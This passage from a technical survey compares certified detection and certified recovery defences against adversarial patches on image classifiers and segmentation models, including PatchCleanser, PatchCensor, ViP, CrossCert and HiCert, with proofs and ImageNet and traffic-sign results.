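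If $f$ also labels the unmasked clean image correctly, all the labels agree and there is no alarm, so the image counts towards silent certified accuracy. Conversely, this detector gives a clean image the correct label without an alarm only if the image has one-mask agreement. The detector's clean accuracy, with alarms counted as errors, therefore equals its silent certified accuracy. It raises a false alarm on every clean image that $f$ labels correctly but that lacks a certificate.

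Images without a certificate have no protection either. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) gives the example of an image of a mud turtle that got 69 votes for "mud turtle" and 53 for "terrapin", a similar animal. With a patch added, all 122 votes were for "terrapin", so the detector accepted the wrong label without raising an alarm.

### Recovery with two masks

Suppose 35 of the 36 masked copies get the label "cat" and one gets "dog". The picture may show a dog, with a patch that fools the classifier on every copy except the one whose mask hides it. Or it may show a cat, with a patch that changes the label of one copy. One-mask agreement on the clean picture rules out neither case. A detector can raise an alarm in both, but a system that has to name the animal must find out which copy is free of the patch.

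PatchCleanser does this by adding a second mask. If the first mask has already hidden the patch, a second one only hides a little more of a clean picture and should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it and probably change the label. The procedure is:

1. Label every copy with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one, and label it again under every second mask. If it keeps its label every time, return that label.
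3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

The certificate requires two-mask agreement on the correct label:

$$f(x\odot m\odot m')=y\quad\text{for every pair of masks } m,m' \text{ in the covering set}.$$

Two-mask agreement includes one-mask agreement, because the two masks may be the same. Again let $m^*$ hide the patch in $x'$. Two-mask agreement rules out the condition under which each step could return a wrong label.

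- Step 1 would need every copy to get the same wrong label, but the copy under $m^*$ gets $y$.
- Step 2 would need a copy with a wrong label, under some mask $m$, to keep that label under every second mask. Adding $m^*$ hides the patch and leaves $x\odot m\odot m^*$, which gets $y$, so the copy fails the test.
- Step 3 would need the most common label to be wrong. In that case the copy under $m^*$ disagrees with it, and step 2 has tested that copy. Since the first mask already hides the patch, every second mask leaves a masked version of the clean image, which gets $y$. The copy passes, and step 2 has already returned $y$.

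The procedure always returns some label, so it returns $y$.

### Model runs for 36 masks

To check whether a test image has a detection certificate, the defender labels the unmasked image and 36 masked copies. The two-mask check for recovery also needs a copy for each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, for a total of 666 masked copies. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) gives the same number. Certifying recovery therefore takes about 18 times as much computation as certifying detection.

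In deployment the difference is usually much smaller. If all 36 one-mask labels agree, PatchCleanser stops after the first round and uses one run fewer than the detector. If one copy disagrees, testing it takes 35 more runs. The procedure needs all 666 runs only in the worst case. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, about 40 times as long as one run of the underlying network. With four masks the time fell to 79 milliseconds, but certified recovery fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

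An attacker can still waste the defender's time by making many copies disagree. Xiang and colleagues prevent this with a variant that takes two copies with different labels, applies both of their masks to the picture, and keeps the copy whose label matches the result. If neither matches, it drops the newer copy. Under two-mask agreement, the copy whose mask hides the patch is never dropped. There are at most 35 of these comparisons, so the total is at most 71 runs. The certificates are the same as before, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

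### Detectors from Minority Reports to PatchCensor

In 2020, McCoyd and others introduced Minority Reports, a detector that slides a mask over every position in the picture. According to Huang and colleagues, the mask is two pixels wider than the patch. The method therefore needs 676 masked copies of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture to cover a 5-pixel patch. It would need more than 36,000 copies of an ImageNet picture for a 32-pixel patch, and it was never practical at that size.

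Minority Reports can tolerate some disagreement before it raises an alarm, so the user can accept less certified detection in exchange for higher clean accuracy. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) lists results for three settings of Minority Reports on CIFAR-10, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Going from the most tolerant setting to the strictest raises certified detection from 43.8% to 77.6% and lowers clean accuracy from 92.4% to 78.8%.

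PatchGuard++ made the idea practical on ImageNet by masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. It uses BagNet, whose features each depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel window. A patch can therefore corrupt only a limited block of features, and masking that block removes the patch's influence. The computationally heavy early layers run only once per picture. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports takes a hundred times as much computation.

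PatchGuard++ ignores a masked copy's label if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but makes certificates harder to get, because the network must label every masked copy of an image correctly and with confidence at or above the threshold. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, a threshold of 0.8 gives 28.0% certified detection and 62.9% clean accuracy, while a threshold of 0.3 gives 45.4% and 56.1%.

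ScaleCert, also from 2021, checks a small set of important neurons for signs of a patch. Huang and colleagues report 55.4% for it on the same test. Their system, PatchCensor, reached 67.2% without retraining and 69.4% after fine-tuning on pictures with missing regions.

PatchCensor uses a vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and passes information between them. It masks a region by blocking the information that flows from that region's tiles to the others. With tiles 16 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch three tiles across and three down. Each mask therefore hides a three-by-three block of tiles, which has 144 possible positions.

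Much of PatchCensor's lead comes from the transformer's ability to cope with missing tiles. Huang and colleagues tested the same number of masks with a ResNet-50, an older type of network with nearly the same clean accuracy. Without fine-tuning, it certified 56.0% of images, compared with 67.2% for the transformer. A transformer also helps with recovery, where PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of images with a vision transformer and 53.0% with a ResNet.

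Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% for PatchCensor, but this figure ignores alarms. Without fine-tuning, only 67.2% of clean images get the correct label and no alarm. Another 14.6% get the correct label but trigger a false alarm, so about 18% of correctly labeled clean images are flagged.

### Detection and recovery on ImageNet

The fairest comparison of certified detection and certified recovery uses the same network and masks for both. Xiang and colleagues made this comparison by running Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's vision transformer and 36 masks. The table also includes other pairs of systems with similar networks. The figures are percentages of ImageNet test images, the patch covers 2% of the image, and an alarm on a clean image counts as an error.

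| System | Network | Promise | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | BagNet | correct label | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchGuard++ | BagNet | correct label or alarm | 56.1 | 45.4 |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | correct label | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| One-mask detector by Huang and colleagues | ResNet | correct label or alarm | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| PatchCleanser | vision transformer | correct label | 83.9 | 62.1 |
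| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | vision transformer | correct label or alarm | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Minority Reports, strictest | vision transformer | correct label or alarm | at most 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Minority Reports, tolerant | vision transformer | correct label or alarm | about 84 | about 60 |

With PatchCleanser's network and masks, detection certifies up to 74.3% of images and recovery certifies 62.1%, but the higher figure comes with more false alarms. Xiang and colleagues don't report the detector's clean accuracy at 74.3%. However, the strictest rule certifies the most images, and under that rule clean accuracy can't exceed the certified share, so it is about ten points below PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%. Making the detector tolerant enough to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy reduced its certified share to about 60%. At that level of clean accuracy there is no reason to prefer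 the detector, since PatchCleanser certifies as many images and guarantees the correct label for each.

The 19-point gap between PatchGuard and PatchGuard++ is less informative because some of it may come from PatchGuard's weaker method of recovery. Both use BagNet, but PatchGuard recovers the label by limiting how much any one region can contribute to the result, without a second round of masks.

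#### Recovery results up to 2026

Later research has improved recovery only a little. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the two rounds of masks to internal features as well as to pixels, which saves computation. Zhou and colleagues ran it on ImageNet in 2026 and got 53.4% certified recovery and 81.4% clean accuracy. It certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described as the state of the art for images with a single label.

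*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but changes how the classifier is trained to handle masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) list 64.9% certified recovery and 82.4% clean accuracy for the resulting system.

Lyu and colleagues report a figure of 75.5% for CertMask, using a single round of masks, but their theorems do not establish it as certified recovery. In the main tests, the masks hide every possible patch at least six times. If the labels for the masked images disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this vote gives the correct label.

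Suppose six copies hide the patch and get the label "dog". If an attacker gets one more copy labeled "dog" and all the rest labeled "cat", no label has exactly six votes, so the system returns "cat". The theorems don't rule out this attack. The 75.5% figure is close to the 74.3% for detection and may well measure one-mask agreement, which proves only detection. The best proven recovery figure here is therefore 64.9%.

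Training matters much more on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested PatchCleanser on German signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs, because the classifiers misread masked signs. With classifiers trained on masked signs, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Against real patches, the ordinary classifiers did slightly worse with PatchCleanser than without it.

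One-mask detection has the same weakness, though Huang and colleagues' results suggest it is milder. On the same collection of signs, with a 2% patch, PatchCensor certified 40.9% of images before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the paper reports 70.3% in one place and 83.7% in another. The traffic-sign results for detection and recovery come from different networks, so they don't measure the gap between the two guarantees.

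#### Larger patches

Detection's lead grows with the size of the patch. The figures below are for ImageNet, with PatchCensor fine-tuned for each size.

| Patch width | Share of the picture | Certified detection, PatchCensor | Certified recovery, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 45.6 | 20.5 |

The gap rises from 7 points to 25, even though PatchCleanser has the more accurate underlying classifier. The size of the masks explains this. For a 112-pixel patch, PatchCleanser's masks are 130 pixels wide. One mask hides a third of the picture, but two can hide almost two thirds, leaving few objects recognisable.

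False alarms also become more common. With a 112-pixel patch, PatchCensor's classifier labels 82.5% of clean images correctly, but the detector raises an alarm on 45% of those correctly labeled images. PatchCleanser still labels more than 80% of clean images correctly at that size and never raises an alarm. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer PatchCleanser, even though it certifies fewer than half as many images.

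### When the patch hides the object

If a patch can hide the whole object, both recovery and certified detection may be impossible. Huang and colleagues give the problem with recovery as another reason to prefer detection, since what remains of the picture may not show what the object was. But one-mask agreement requires the correct label even when a mask covers the object, and that mask hides at least as much as the patch does. If the background isn't enough to recover the label, the image will usually fail the detection test as well.

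A better detector would not solve this problem. Suppose two clean photographs of a lawn are identical except that one has a cat where the other has a dog, and a patch can cover either animal. An attacker can then turn the cat photograph into an exact copy of the dog photograph. Any detector that correctly accepts the dog photograph will also accept the attacked cat photograph as a dog. It can catch the attack only if it also raises a false alarm on the clean dog photograph.

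Huang and colleagues tested their argument by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures inside a blank frame. When the pictures shrank from 32 to 20 pixels wide, the share that PatchCensor certified fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. PatchGuard's share fell from 53.2% to 10.8%, and the share for derandomized smoothing, which votes over narrow strips, fell from 51.9% to 1.0%. Among the 20% of ImageNet pictures with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, compared with 18.7% and 11.0% for the other two.

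These results show that small objects are a serious problem for recovery methods that look at one small piece of the picture at a time. They provide little evidence about recovery with masks, which leaves most of the picture visible. Huang and colleagues, who learned of PatchCleanser only after finishing their draft, describe it as a detection method and leave it out of these tests.

Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certifies larger objects more often on ImageNet. The type of object also matters, with a certified share of 100% for hamsters and 4% for Appenzellers, a breed of dog. Detection should have an advantage on objects that remain recognisable under any one mask but not under two.

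### Counting patches as a distance

Tramèr's half-distance theorem applies only to mathematical distances. The number of patches is a distance but patch size is not, so the theorem connects to masks through the number of patches. The connection below is derived here and is not a published result.

For a fixed patch size, the distance $d(a,b)$ between pictures $a$ and $b$ is the smallest number of patches that together contain every pixel where they differ. This distance is zero only for identical pictures, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality. For example, if two patches contain all the differences between $a$ and $b$, and three contain all those between $b$ and $c$, then the five together contain all the differences between $a$ and $c$. An attacker with one patch can change $a$ into any picture at a distance of at most 1 from it, and no others.

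The first half of the theorem shows that a detector that withstands two patches can be turned into a classifier that recovers from one. The second half needs a midpoint between the clean picture and the attacked one. If they are two patches apart, undoing one patch gives a picture that is one patch away from each, so a classifier that recovers from one patch can be turned into a detector that withstands two. Detecting a single patch has no counterpart in recovery, because the classifier would have to recover from half a patch, which doesn't exist.

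The general constructions must search through everything a patch might contain, which is not feasible. Masking only requires trying every place where a patch might be. If a clean image has two-mask agreement on the correct label, PatchCleanser recovers that label from any one-patch attack. Under the same condition, a detector can handle two patches by comparing the predicted label of the unmasked image with those of every copy under one or two masks. Some pair of masks hides both patches and restores the correct label, so the detector raises an alert whenever the unmasked image gets a wrong label.

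PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet is therefore also the share of images with certified detection against two patches, each covering 2% of the image. The two patches can be side by side, so the guarantee also covers a single patch of 32 by 64 pixels. The detector raises no alarm on the clean image as long as the classifier also labels the unmasked image correctly.

Certified detection against $K$ patches requires the classifier to predict the correct label under every combination of $K$ masks, while certified recovery requires this under every combination of $2K$ masks. Xiang and colleagues give the requirement for recovery, and Zhou and colleagues note that for two patches, detection takes two masks and recovery takes four.

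Published results for recovery therefore also show how the promises compare against two patches:

| Two patches on ImageNet, each | Certified detection (derived) | Certified recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues | 68.2 | 45.8 |
| 16 pixels wide, Zhou and colleagues | 63.5 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels wide, Zhou and colleagues | 53.4 | 15.6 |

The gaps of 22 to 38 points are much larger than the 12-point gap for a single patch, because four masks hide far more of the picture than two. The first row comes from only 500 images, but a 22-point gap is too large to be chance.

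A detector for two patches would be slow, since it needs up to 667 runs on every image it accepts, whereas PatchCleanser usually needs 36. It would also raise an alarm on every clean image without two-mask agreement. With PatchCleanser's vision transformer and a 2% patch size, that would lower clean accuracy from 83.9% to at most 62.1%. Certifying recovery from two patches takes far more computation. With 36 masks, applying one to four at a time gives 66,711 different copies of the image, about a hundred times as many as for detection.

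## Models that carry both certificates

Comparing one system's detector with another system's classifier mixes the effect of the guarantee with the effects of the network, the training and the masks. A few systems provide both certificates with one model. On ImageNet, the gap between certified detection and certified recovery is about 34 percentage points in one of them and 5 in another.

### A label for every pixel

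*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces a patch defence called Demasked Smoothing. It works with ready-made segmentation models without retraining and can provide either kind of certificate for each pixel.

For detection, the defence uses a covering set of vertical strips and hides one strip at a time. An inpainting model, ZITS, fills in the hidden strip, and the segmentation model labels the result. A pixel passes if its label is the same in the original picture and in every filled-in copy; otherwise the system raises an alarm for that pixel. The proof is the one-mask argument applied to each pixel. Inpainting doesn't weaken it, because ZITS receives only the unmasked pixels, so any copy whose strip hides the patch comes out the same with or without an attack.

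Recovery uses the same two models but hides much more of the picture:

1. Divide the picture into columns as wide as the patch and number them 1 to 5, over and over.
2. Make five copies, each showing only the columns with one number. Each copy hides about four fifths of the picture.
3. Fill in and label every copy.
4. Give each pixel the label with the most votes.

A patch touches at most two neighbouring columns, so it can change at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel, at least three votes survive any attack, and the majority label stays the same. If only four agree, an attacker can change two of those votes and win three to two. Both certificates therefore require all five copies to agree, but the copies used for recovery show far less of the image.

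The inpainting step matters because a segmentation model has to label hidden pixels too, and ordinary models treat a black strip as an object in the scene. On 200 images from ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, removing the inpainting reduced the certified share of pixels from 62.9% to 21.2% for detection and from 47.1% to 18.6% for recovery.

#### Unequal patch sizes

Yatsura and colleagues report both kinds of certificate on ADE20K, counting only certified pixels that also have the correct label. They certify 63% of pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%. They ran the same tests on COCO-Stuff-10K.

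| Pictures and model | Certified detection, 1% patch | Certified recovery, 0.5% patch | Segmentation quality, ordinary output | Segmentation quality, recovery output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | 63.6 | 46.2 | 53.1 | 24.9 |
| ADE20K, Swin-B | 61.4 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 22.4 |
| ADE20K, PSPNet | 60.6 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 19.2 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 47.1 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 21.9 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, DeepLab v3 | 46.6 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 23.1 |

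The quality measure is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area, then averages the results over the classes.

The paper does not report detection and recovery at the same patch size, but its figures set a minimum for the gap between them. A detection certificate against a 1% patch also covers every smaller patch, so at 0.5% detection certifies at least as many pixels as the table shows. Its lead over recovery at that size is therefore at least 15 to 18 points, depending on the model. Narrower strips made for the smaller patch might widen the lead.

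This gap comes from the masks that voting requires, not from retraining, since both tasks use the same weights. Reconstructing a scene from a fifth of its pixels also roughly halves segmentation quality on clean ADE20K pictures, whereas the detector leaves the ordinary output unchanged. Small objects are affected most. In classes that usually fill much of the picture, such as buildings and sky, detection with BEiT-B certifies on average 57% of the pixels and recovery certifies 41%. Averaged over all classes, the figures are 33% and 13%.

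A different recovery method might do better. Yatsura and colleagues thought it was unclear how to extend PatchCleanser to segmentation, because every hidden pixel needs a label. Inpainting seems to solve this problem. The two-mask proof only requires identical masked pictures to get identical labels, so it should work for each pixel separately, with strips that hide much less than four fifths of the picture. How many pixels it would certify is unknown.

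On five GPUs, certifying the 2,000 ADE20K validation images took about 2 hours for detection and 1.2 hours for recovery. Detection usually takes less computation than recovery, but here it took more because it needs more masks. Unlike the detection check, the recovery vote can also certify an image that may already contain a patch.

#### Alarms on part of a picture

When an image classifier raises an alarm, the system loses its only label, whereas a segmentation model can flag some pixels and keep its labels for the rest. A car, for example, could treat the flagged pixels as unknown and keep using the labels for the road ahead. The certificates for all the certified pixels hold simultaneously, with no probability of failure, because the defence involves no random sampling.

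The flagged area does not show where the patch is, because a small patch can change labels far from it. In one demonstration, a patch on a car's rear window changed the labels across much of a street scene. The alarm covered building and road pixels that had passed the check on the clean picture.

False alarms are common. Yatsura and colleagues report a rate of 20.0% for BEiT-B on ADE20K, defined as a share of correctly labelled pixels. However, the percentages for false alarms and certified pixels add up to 83.6% whether the masks are columns or rows, which suggests that both are shares of all pixels. In that case, the detector flags about 24% of the pixels that the model labels correctly. A system that rejected a picture whenever the detector flagged any pixel would probably reject almost every clean picture.

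### One transformer with few or many tiles missing

Matched figures for the two certificates are available in image classification. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) uses a vision transformer for both. The transformer divides a picture 224 pixels wide into a 14 by 14 grid of tiles and can run with some of them missing. It starts from a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer trained partly by reconstructing pictures with missing tiles.

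ViP certifies detection with the rule that Huang and colleagues use in PatchCensor, dropping a small block of tiles at every position in turn. It certifies recovery by keeping only a column 19 pixels wide, dropping the tiles that lie entirely outside it, and taking a vote over all 224 column positions. A 32-pixel patch touches 50 of these columns, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 100 votes.

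The detector needs no extra training, but for recovery Li and colleagues train the network on narrow columns for another 30 epochs. The two certificates therefore come from networks with the same design and starting point but different final weights.

On ImageNet, the detector's network labels 83.7% of clean images correctly, and the recovery system labels 70.4% correctly. The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap between the certified shares is this difference in clean accuracy and how much is left over. All figures except the patch widths are percentages or percentage points.

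| Patch width | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Gap | From lower clean accuracy | From harder certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels (1%) | 74.6 | 45.0 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 16.3 |
| 32 pixels (2%) | 74.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| 40 pixels (3%) | 70.9 | 35.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Most of the growth in the gap comes from the size of the tiles. Any patch between 18 and 33 pixels wide touches at most three tiles in each direction, so the detector uses the same masks for 24- and 32-pixel patches and certifies the same images. But the recovery vote accounts for every extra pixel. From 32 to 40 pixels, where the detector also needs larger masks, the gap grows by only one point.

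The detector raises a false alarm on about 11% of correctly labelled images at 32 pixels and 15% at 40. Even if these false alarms count as errors, it labels 74.6% of clean images correctly at 32 pixels and 70.9% at 40, slightly more than the recovery system does.

#### The effect of narrow columns

Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raises the recovery system's clean accuracy from 70.4% to 75.8%, but its certified share against a 32-pixel patch barely changes, from 40.3% to 40.4%. Each vote uses more of the image, but the patch touches 68 columns instead of 50, so the top label needs a larger lead to be certified.

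Recovery can work without narrow columns. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues list ViP's recovery at 70.8% clean and 41.4% certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch. In their tests, PatchCURE, which uses two rounds of masks, scored 11 points higher on clean accuracy and 12 points higher on certified accuracy. Most of the loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from voting over small pieces of the picture.

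One-mask and two-mask agreement differ by 12 points on PatchCleanser's vision transformer, which gives a rough idea of how much the stricter two-mask condition matters. If the difference were the same on ViP's network, that condition would account for about a third of ViP's 34-point gap, and voting over narrow columns would account for the rest. This is only an estimate, because nobody in these comparisons ran the two-mask test on ViP's MAE network.

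One advantage of voting, which Li and colleagues emphasise, is that the system can label a picture without being given the patch size, because it uses the same columns whatever the size. ViP's detector and PatchCleanser both need a maximum size in advance.

The choice of masks also changes the detection figure. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues reran ViP's detector and got 74.0% for a 32-pixel patch, close to the original figure. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, they applied the same rule to an MAE network but blanked out pixels instead of dropping tiles. Certified detection was 69.3%, and 16.0% of correctly labelled images caused false alarms. Li and colleagues also tried dropping whole vertical bands, which lowered certified detection for a 32-pixel patch from 74.6% to 70.6% but cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds in one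 test.

#### Two patches under one mask

ViP can also certify detection against two patches, wherever they are. Li and colleagues treat opposite edges of the picture as joined, so a mask that leaves on the right continues on the left. One square window can then cover any two patches if its side is half the picture's width plus the width of a patch, measured in tiles. For two 32-pixel patches, the window is 10 tiles wide and hides just over half of the picture's area.

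With these windows, ViP certifies detection for 33.3% of ImageNet images, compared with the 62.1% that follows from two-mask agreement on PatchCleanser's transformer. The networks differ, but mask size probably explains much of the gap, since two separate masks hide at most about a sixth of the picture. ViP runs its network on 196 window positions, far fewer than the 666 masked copies that two-mask agreement needs.

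### A recovered label with an alarm

Demasked Smoothing and ViP make the user choose between detection and recovery. Running a one-mask detector alongside PatchCleanser would not work well, because the detector raises an alarm whenever the masked copies disagree, which is exactly when PatchCleanser needs its second round. Nearly every label recovered from a successful attack would therefore come with an alarm, even when the label was correct.

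*CrossCert* runs two recovery systems side by side, a slightly modified PatchCleanser and one that takes a vote over narrow strips of the image. It returns PatchCleanser's label. It raises an alarm if the two systems disagree, or if PatchCleanser finds no masked copy of the image whose label stays the same whichever second mask is added.

If both systems certify recovery of the same label, no attack can change either answer, so the output is correct and raises no alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this an unwavering certificate. If only the voting system certifies recovery, and both agree on the clean image, an attacker may still make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, but the two answers then differ and set off the alarm. Some images get a detection certificate even if neither system certifies recovery. For each patch position, CrossCert lists the wrong labels that each system might give without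 an alarm. If no wrong label appears on both lists for the same position, the attacker cannot make both systems return the same wrong label.

The ImageNet results below use a vision transformer, and all figures are percentages.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Certified correct label with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7 | 67.8 | 61.9 | 44.7 |
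| 2% | 81.8 | 63.2 | 57.8 | 39.5 |
| 3% | 81.6 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 35.5 |

The gap between certified detection and certified recovery is only 5 to 6 points and shrinks slightly as the patch grows. With a ResNet, it falls from 5.2 to 3.7 points. The gap is small because, in CrossCert, every image with certified recovery also has certified detection, and the second system adds only a few more. When Zhou and colleagues ran PatchCensor's one-mask check on the same kind of pre-trained transformer, it certified detection for 66.2% of images at a 2% patch, 8.4 points more than recovery.

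CrossCert's detection figures also include images that may trigger an alarm when clean. At a 2% patch, its silent certified accuracy is between 39.5% and 63.2%.

CrossCert certifies protection for another 5.3% of images at that size compared with PatchCleanser alone. But an attacker may be able to trigger needless alarms on up to 18.3% of images, which PatchCleanser alone would have labeled correctly without an alarm. The attacker cannot trigger alarms on the 39.5% of images with an unwavering certificate.

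In the same tests, differences in training and masks were enough to put certified recovery above certified detection. With a ResNet and a 1% patch, PatchCleanser certified recovery for 58.3% of images, while a separate one-mask detector certified detection for only 56.3%. Recovery could not exceed detection if both used the same trained network and masks, because predictions that agree under every pair of masks also agree under every single mask.

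## HiCert: more certified images, more false alarms

When the masked copies of a clean image disagree, the one-mask detector raises a false alarm and gives no certificate. With an MAE network on ImageNet and a 2% patch, this happens with 13.2% of clean images. An attacker who adds a patch to one of these images may get a wrong label and make the alarm disappear.

In *HiCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that protects almost all of these images. By the usual measure, it certifies nearly every image that the network labels correctly, but its silent certified accuracy is lower than the one-mask detector's.

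### How a patch makes the copies agree

A classifier might correctly label a clean 50 km/h sign and most of its masked copies "50", but label a few copies "100". An attacker can then place a patch in the region that is masked in one of those few copies, and design it so that the classifier outputs "100" whenever the patch is visible. The copy that hides the patch is unchanged by the attack, so its label is still "100". Every copy now has the same wrong label as the full image, so the detector raises no alarm.

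This works only in some places. If the patch lies under a mask whose copy gets the correct label, that copy's label will differ from any wrong label on the full image. The attacker therefore depends on the wrongly labelled copies. Zhou and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the network usually labels these copies with low confidence. Confidence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to its chosen label.

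### HiCert's rule and its proof

HiCert uses the same classifier and masks as the one-mask detector, plus a confidence threshold $\tau$. Write $c(x\odot m)$ for the network's confidence in its label for the copy of $x$ under mask $m$. A clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ gets a certificate if every wrongly labelled copy has confidence below the threshold:

$$c(x\odot m)<\tau\quad\text{for every mask } m \text{ with } f(x\odot m)\neq y.$$

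An image with no wrongly labelled copies passes automatically, so HiCert certifies everything that one-mask agreement does.

In use, HiCert accepts an input $\hat{x}$ only if every copy has the same label as the full image and confidence of at least $\tau$. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

To prove the certificate is valid, let $x'$ be a patched version of a certified image $x$, and suppose $x'$ gets a wrong label. Some mask $m^*$ hides the whole patch, so $x'\odot m^*=x\odot m^*$, and this masked copy has the same label and confidence as before the attack.

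- If the copy's label is $y$, it differs from the wrong label $f(x')$ and sets off the alarm.
- If the copy has a wrong label other than $f(x')$, the disagreement again sets off the alarm.
- If the copy's label is the same wrong label $f(x')$, its confidence is below $\tau$ because $x$ has a certificate, and the low confidence sets off the alarm.

Suppose two copies of the 50 km/h sign get the label "100", with confidences of 0.55 and 0.62. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies the sign. After the attack, every copy may get the label "100", but the copy that hides the patch keeps its old confidence, which is below the threshold, so HiCert raises an alarm. But a genuine 100 km/h sign triggers a false alarm if just one of its copies has a confidence of 0.7.

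At $\tau=0$ HiCert is the one-mask detector. At $\tau=1$ it is the always-alarm detector. The threshold sets where HiCert lies between the two.

Some images remain uncertified even at 0.9. One shows a combination lock, which the network labels "padlock" with confidence 0.95 when a mask hides the dial. Another has the correct label "flagpole" but also shows a church, and the network labels it "church" with confidence 0.96 when a mask hides the flag. Both answers are reasonable, since the masked pictures look like a padlock and a church.

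HiCert runs the network no more times than the one-mask detector does, because each run gives both the label and the confidence. With 36 masks, HiCert took 155 milliseconds per image. With four larger masks, the time fell to 20 milliseconds and the share of certified images hardly changed, but false alarms rose by about five percentage points.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives results for a 2% patch and an MAE network that labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. False alarms are given as a percentage of correctly labelled clean test images, and all other figures as a percentage of all clean test images. The alarm totals are sums of the relevant cases in Zhou and colleagues' breakdown.

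| Threshold | Certified accuracy | Silent certified accuracy | False alarms | Alarms on all clean images | Images without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-mask) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 16.0 | 24.1 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 25.6 | 34.9 | 18.4 |
| 0.6 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 30.9 | 40.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | 81.2 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 2.5 |

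At a threshold of 0.8, certified accuracy is 82.0%, only half a point below the network's clean accuracy. But HiCert raises an alarm on nearly half of the clean images that the network labels correctly, and silent certified accuracy falls from 69.3% to 42.4%.

No threshold could have raised HiCert's silent certified accuracy above the one-mask detector's. HiCert accepts a correctly labelled clean image only if every masked copy also gets the correct label. This condition is one-mask agreement, so the one-mask detector also accepts and certifies every image that counts towards HiCert's silent certified accuracy. All 12.7 points that HiCert adds to certified accuracy come from images that set off the alarm even without an attack.

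By this measure HiCert also does worse than PatchCleanser, which certified recovery for 62.1% of images against a patch of the same size. The networks differ, but the gap of about 20 points is large.

#### The opposite use of a threshold

HiCert and PatchGuard++ both use a confidence threshold, but PatchGuard++ ignores copies with low confidence, while HiCert treats them as suspicious. When Zhou and colleagues ran both rules on the same network with the threshold at 0.8, both accepted and certified the same 42.4% of images. The rules differ on another 39.6%. The network labels these images correctly, but each has at least one copy with low confidence and no wrongly labelled copy with high confidence. HiCert certifies these images and raises an alarm on all of them, while PatchGuard++ accepts them without a certificate.

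PatchGuard++ therefore raises false alarms on only 0.7% of correctly labelled images, but it leaves 57.6% of all images without a certificate. Xiang and Mittal designed it to make normal predictions on clean images and raise an alarm only under attack. At equal thresholds, the two rules give the same silent certified accuracy.

#### Other images, networks and patch sizes

The HiCert and PatchGuard++ rules accept and certify the same correctly labelled images, so the published PatchGuard++ results also give HiCert's silent certified accuracy on other datasets. On German traffic signs with a 2% patch, HiCert at 0.8 raises certified accuracy from 74.3% to 91.7% but lowers silent certified accuracy from 74.3% to 54.1%. False alarms rise from about 24% to 45% of correctly labelled signs. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, certified accuracy rises from 75.0% to 88.4%, while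 silent certified accuracy falls to 52.0%.

The threshold's effect depends on the network. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.8 raises certified accuracy by 5.2 points with an ordinary vision transformer, from 64.9% to 70.1%, and by 17.7 points with a ResNet.

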